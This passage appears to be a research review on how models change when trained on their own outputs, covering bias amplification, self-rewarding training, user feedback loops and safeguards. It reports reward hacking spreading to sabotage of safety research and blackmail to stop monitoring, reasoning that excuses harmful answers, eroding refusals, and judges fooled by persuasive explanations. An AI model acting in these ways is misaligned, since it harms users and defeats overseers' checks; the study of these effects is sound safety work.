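Fine-tuning of any kind can change a measure like this. Training on emotionally neutral replies made three models choose "worthy" 14 to 24 percentage points more often. But in every comparison, training on a belief made models choose that belief more often still.

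Another comparison bears more directly on ownership. The researchers presented the same sentences as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the rate at which the model chose the trained belief.

| Model | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet |
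|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

The model's own replies had the largest effect, but the effect of Sam's thoughts was at least three-quarters as large. The model's own thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so a first-person label can't have mattered most. Format may explain the pattern better, because the questionnaire also scored replies in a conversation, which the first version matches most closely.

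It is also doubtful that the models acquired a belief specifically about themselves, because their answers about themselves, about Sam, and about Jordan, whom the training never mentioned, all shifted by similar amounts. Training may simply have made some replies more probable whatever the question. When Wu and colleagues subtracted how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, only 6.1 points of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B remained, and that remainder was not specific to the trained belief.

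The study resembles Bem's self-perception theory in that the models inferred a belief that would explain a reaction. But GPT-4o had produced the reactions, not the models themselves. Bem's theory also predicts that an outside reason for the behaviour should weaken the inference, as a twenty-dollar payment did for Festinger and Carlsmith's students. The equivalent test would be to train a model on the "incapable" reactions along with an instruction to play someone who feels incapable. Research on models that cheat includes a similar experiment.

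### Five rounds of a model's own text

Wu and colleagues trained each model once, but a bias can grow only if a model learns from its own outputs repeatedly. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran five rounds of this training with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using short biographies of people in 28 professions.

The researchers first trained the model on 27,752 biographies written by people. In each later round, the model wrote a new set of biographies and trained on those. In one version of the experiment, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones. To measure gender bias, the researchers had the model identify the profession in real biographies and calculated a gap score from the difference in its accuracy for men and women. If it recognised female nurses far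 more often than male ones, that would add a lot to the score. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%.

| Round | Gap score, continued text | MMLU, continued text | Gap score, whole biographies | MMLU, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
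| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The paper's main claim is that bias grows before general ability falls much, and the first-round results support it. But the bias did not keep growing in both versions. In the version with whole biographies, the gap peaked in round two and had nearly returned to its starting value by round five, when the model scored no better than chance on MMLU. Training on the human biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2 before the model was trained on any of its own text.

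Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity improved throughout, so a developer tracking only perplexity would see no problem. But they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement mostly reflects the text becoming more predictable.

The model in this experiment imitates biographies in which some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, and it does not defend any decision. The sampling method may exaggerate the imbalance. The experiment used a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours tokens that were already likely. In a choice between two tokens, this multiplies the log-odds by 1/0.9, so a 60% preference would become 61% after one round and 67% after five, even if the model copied its own text perfectly each time. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites a similar 2024 result, in which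 repeatedly continuing a text amplified bias by 15% to 30% over several generations.

### Whether keeping the original data helps

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' text drift from the original data and lose its rarer content. They called this model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid it by adding generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data. Proskurina and colleagues, summarising later work, write that the result depends on how the generated text is produced and how much human data remains.

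Part of the disagreement is therefore about what happens to the original human text. Even when developers keep all of it, its share of the data shrinks with each round. If each round adds as much generated text as the original corpus contained, human text makes up half of the data after one round and a sixth after five.

Retained data may also protect quality better than it prevents bias. When the model continued real biographies, people had written roughly half of every training text, yet this version had the larger gap by round five. The human half was always the opening, so mixing in complete human biographies might work better. But at best, human text limits a model to the biases that people already have.

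### Models that grade or teach themselves

Unlike the biography experiment, self-rewarding training includes a review step. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes how a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers. The updated model then writes and scores the next set of answers.

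The same model writes and judges the answers, which would seem to encourage self-justification, but the method compares those answers only with one another. Being equally lenient towards all of them therefore has no effect, and training amplifies the model's preferences for some kinds of answer over others.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding training in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. This reward makes already likely answers more likely, much as rewarding agreement reinforces existing tendencies in the insurer's loop, so selection is enough to explain the result.

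Training can also change behaviour that nobody was selecting for. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models every ten steps during 200 steps of training in which each model invented coding problems and then solved them. The models' responses to harmful requests became gradually less safe. Forgetting is a likely cause, since the training rewarded working code and did nothing to maintain refusals. Training a second copy of each model on the same number of problems from another source would show whether it mattered that the models invented their own.

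Stored records can have a similar effect without any training. In another of their experiments, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies from its own programming work over three rounds. With those notes in its context window, the share of requests for risky code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent may simply have become more inclined to finish any task it was given, because its notes were about how to finish programming tasks.

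Shao and colleagues also wrote fictional work histories for several models, in which some responses had received good feedback. The models often repeated such a response even where it was plainly wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a medical assistant, responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. The model had not written the history and could have given the same reply by copying whatever was marked as successful, so this result doesn't establish loyalty to past conduct.

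### Loops that pass through users

A model's outputs can also come back to it through the people who read them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could lock a whole population into a false belief, because the model and its users each wrongly treat the other as an independent source.

Suppose ten people each have one piece of evidence about some question. A chatbot combines their views and tells each of them that there are ten pieces of evidence. Anyone who treats this as independent of their own evidence adds the two together and gets eleven, counting their own piece twice. If all ten people do this and the chatbot learns from them again, it counts 110. Everyone becomes very confident although nobody has found anything new, and later evidence hardly changes their minds.

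In the mathematical version, people keep gathering evidence, and the group converges on the truth exactly when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the chatbot's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the chatbot. With 100 people, the group never converges on the truth if both trust values exceed 0.1. The model makes the strong but not absurd assumption that people never discount the chatbot's answer for containing their own views.

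The other evidence is weaker. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people's opinions gathered near one end of the scale on each of four topics. These changes took place in the context window, so they are not evidence of what training does.

The researchers then analyzed WildChat, a collection of real conversations from 167,062 users of a site that provided access to ChatGPT. If newer versions learn from users and feed the same ideas back, the variety of users' ideas should fall faster after each version change. On the main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics or religion, variety fell faster after all three changes. But over the whole period, it fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones. Only two of six analyses that followed individual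 users were statistically significant. New versions also differ in many ways besides the data they learned from, and the researchers say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur.

If the hypothesis is right, opinions become entrenched because of double counting, which can happen without anyone in the loop defending an earlier opinion.

### Reasoning that excuses what training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own actions, as training makes its better-scoring responses more likely. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B this way on five tasks. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The others rewarded a consistent preference, such as choosing safe options over gambles or a small payoff now over a larger one later. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, including its reasoning,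 and trained on the best and the worst.

The researchers then tested the models on new prompts, adding written principles that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. As training went on, the models followed the principles less, and their reasoning explained the principles away more. One model wrote in its reasoning that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. The same trend appeared in the tasks unrelated to safety.

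Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the reasoning on a five-point scale, from genuine to bent towards a fixed conclusion. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the model's, so the model's scores are probably reasonable.

The design encouraged excuses, because in the four tasks about preferences the prompt told the model to state which answer it thought correct before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the models followed the principles more often, and the trend was less smooth but usually remained. They also ran each experiment only once, on a single small model.

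Of the training experiments, this one is the closest to self-justification, because the model's reasoning makes a trained habit look right. But selection produced the habit by rewarding certain answers. When a model strongly favours an answer and the prompt requires it to discuss principles that forbid that answer, an excuse is the most natural text to connect the two.

Models may learn to excuse harmful behavior without having produced it themselves. Howe and Carroll cite work by Chua and colleagues in which models learned to play down dangerous actions after imitating harmful answers that people had curated. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on equally rewarded responses, one on its own and the other on a different model's, and count how often each makes excuses.

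The excuses also appeared only during testing, so they never became training data, unlike the explanations in the insurer's records.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that exits before any test can fail. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack during training also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When a prompt used during training described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not show the wider misconduct.

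In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They then measured misconduct in unrelated scenarios, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat, its average misconduct score was between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training prompt stated that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated.

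The difference between cheating with and without permission looks a lot like the difference between being paid twenty dollars and one dollar to lie in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Permission gives the cheating an outside explanation, so it implies little about the model that did it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) similarly describes the spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

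But the same pattern appears when the trained behaviour needs no excuse. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the training prompts mentioned capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

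Tan and colleagues suggest that the higher the probability a model already gives a text, the less training on that text changes the model. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If a prompt raises the probability to 95%, the loss falls to about 0.05, and training has little left to change. This explanation is statistical and doesn't require the model to have an opinion about itself. As it predicts, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompts that brought out a bad behaviour most strongly before training were also the best at preventing the model from learning it.

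Jose and Stastny's main experiment is harder to reconcile with self-justification. Before teaching the model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, held to that view in debates, and judged its own cheating more favourably. If misconduct spreads because cheating conflicts with a model's idea of good behaviour, this view should have limited the spread. Instead, after the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

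Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between cheating and misconduct the model had already learned. They also doubt that the belief was deeply held, so the experiment is an imperfect test of what a sincere belief would do. It does show that a model's past conduct can change it for the worse even when the model approves of that conduct.

Teaching a model to cheat does not very reliably lead to more serious misconduct either. In 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute taught several openly available models to cheat, but serious misconduct followed only in some tests and some models. They saw no clear benefit from describing cheating as acceptable, although they tried each wording in a single run on a model with 7 billion weights. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another attempt that produced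 cheating without serious misconduct.

### A model's own outputs against another model's

If a model treats its past behavior as evidence of what it is like, training on its own bad answers should affect it more than training on another model's. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Conditional misalignment*. They prompted GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained each model on its own answers and on the other's.

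When later given the same prompt and asked unrelated questions, GPT-4.1 gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's. This difference is what the surprise explanation predicts, because a model's own writing is easier for it to predict. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same difference in a similar experiment, but Qwen3-32B did not. The training data did not identify who had written the answers, so these results do not show what effect an ownership label would have.

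The table shows how much of the loop each of these experiments included.

| Study | Whose outputs | Length of training | What selected the training data | Authorship compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o's | One round | The researchers | Yes, but format also varied |
| Proskurina and colleagues | The model's own | Five rounds | Nothing | No |
| Howe and Carroll | The model's own | Ten rounds | Rewards for set answers | No |
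| Jose and Stastny | The model's own | 24 steps | Faulty tests | No |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Its own or another model's | One round | A filter | Yes, without labels |

None of these studies let a model choose which of its own decisions to learn from while also varying the label on those decisions. A full experiment could place the label "your decision" only where the model reviews its records, only in the training text, in both places or in neither, and run several rounds of each. If a preference grew faster only when the label appeared during review, biased selection would be responsible. If the label in the training text mattered even when an outside rule had selected the records, an explanation closer to Bem's theory would be worth considering.

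### Safeguards

Correcting the source of the reward has the clearest support. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained on the same kind of coding problem with the loopholes closed did not learn to cheat, and their misconduct scores stayed low. For the insurer, this would mean judging decisions by investigated outcomes instead of the model's account of them. However, developers have to find a loophole before they can close it.

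A judge model may not be independent if it comes from the same family as the model it judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more often judges preferred responses from their own family than human raters did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. Most pairings of judge and related model still showed a bias. *Beyond the Surface* found that two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B also favoured their own responses compared with its reference judgements. A company that has one version of a model review another version's records may therefore gain less than it expects.

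A persuasive explanation can mislead even an unrelated judge model. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B to check whether answers followed the written principles. As training progressed, there were more cases where it identified a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer when the reasoning was included. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake on at most two of about 60 test examples. Having a judge assess the answer first, without the explanation, would take little extra work and might prevent many of these errors.

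Some developers may restart from an earlier version of the model each round so that changes to the weights don't accumulate. Proskurina and colleagues tried this with the continued biographies. After five rounds, the MMLU score was 39.1, compared with 32.1 when each version built on the last. The gap score still reached 17.9, compared with 19.4 when each version built on the last, because the generated text carried the bias from round to round.

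Mixing helpful data into harmful training data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to answer inside a code template resembling the insecure training examples. Adding the helpful data afterwards worked better. When a model trained only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful examples, its rate of misaligned answers under the same template fell to 0.41%.

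Describing bad behaviour as acceptable during training has a similar weakness. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model misbehaved under harmless prompts, including one that called it "maximally truth-seeking". The original model did not misbehave under that prompt.

Tests for such changes therefore need to cover more than standard questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a trained model's internal activity with that of a matched copy trained on harmless data, since any fine-tuning shifts the readings. It also found that training on harmful examples without reasoning can change a model's immediate answers more than the answers it gives after reasoning. With reasoning switched off, one model's behaviour worsened by 30 percentage points when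 75% of the training data was harmful. An insurer that tested each update only with reasoning switched on could miss a change affecting every claim the model answers without reasoning.
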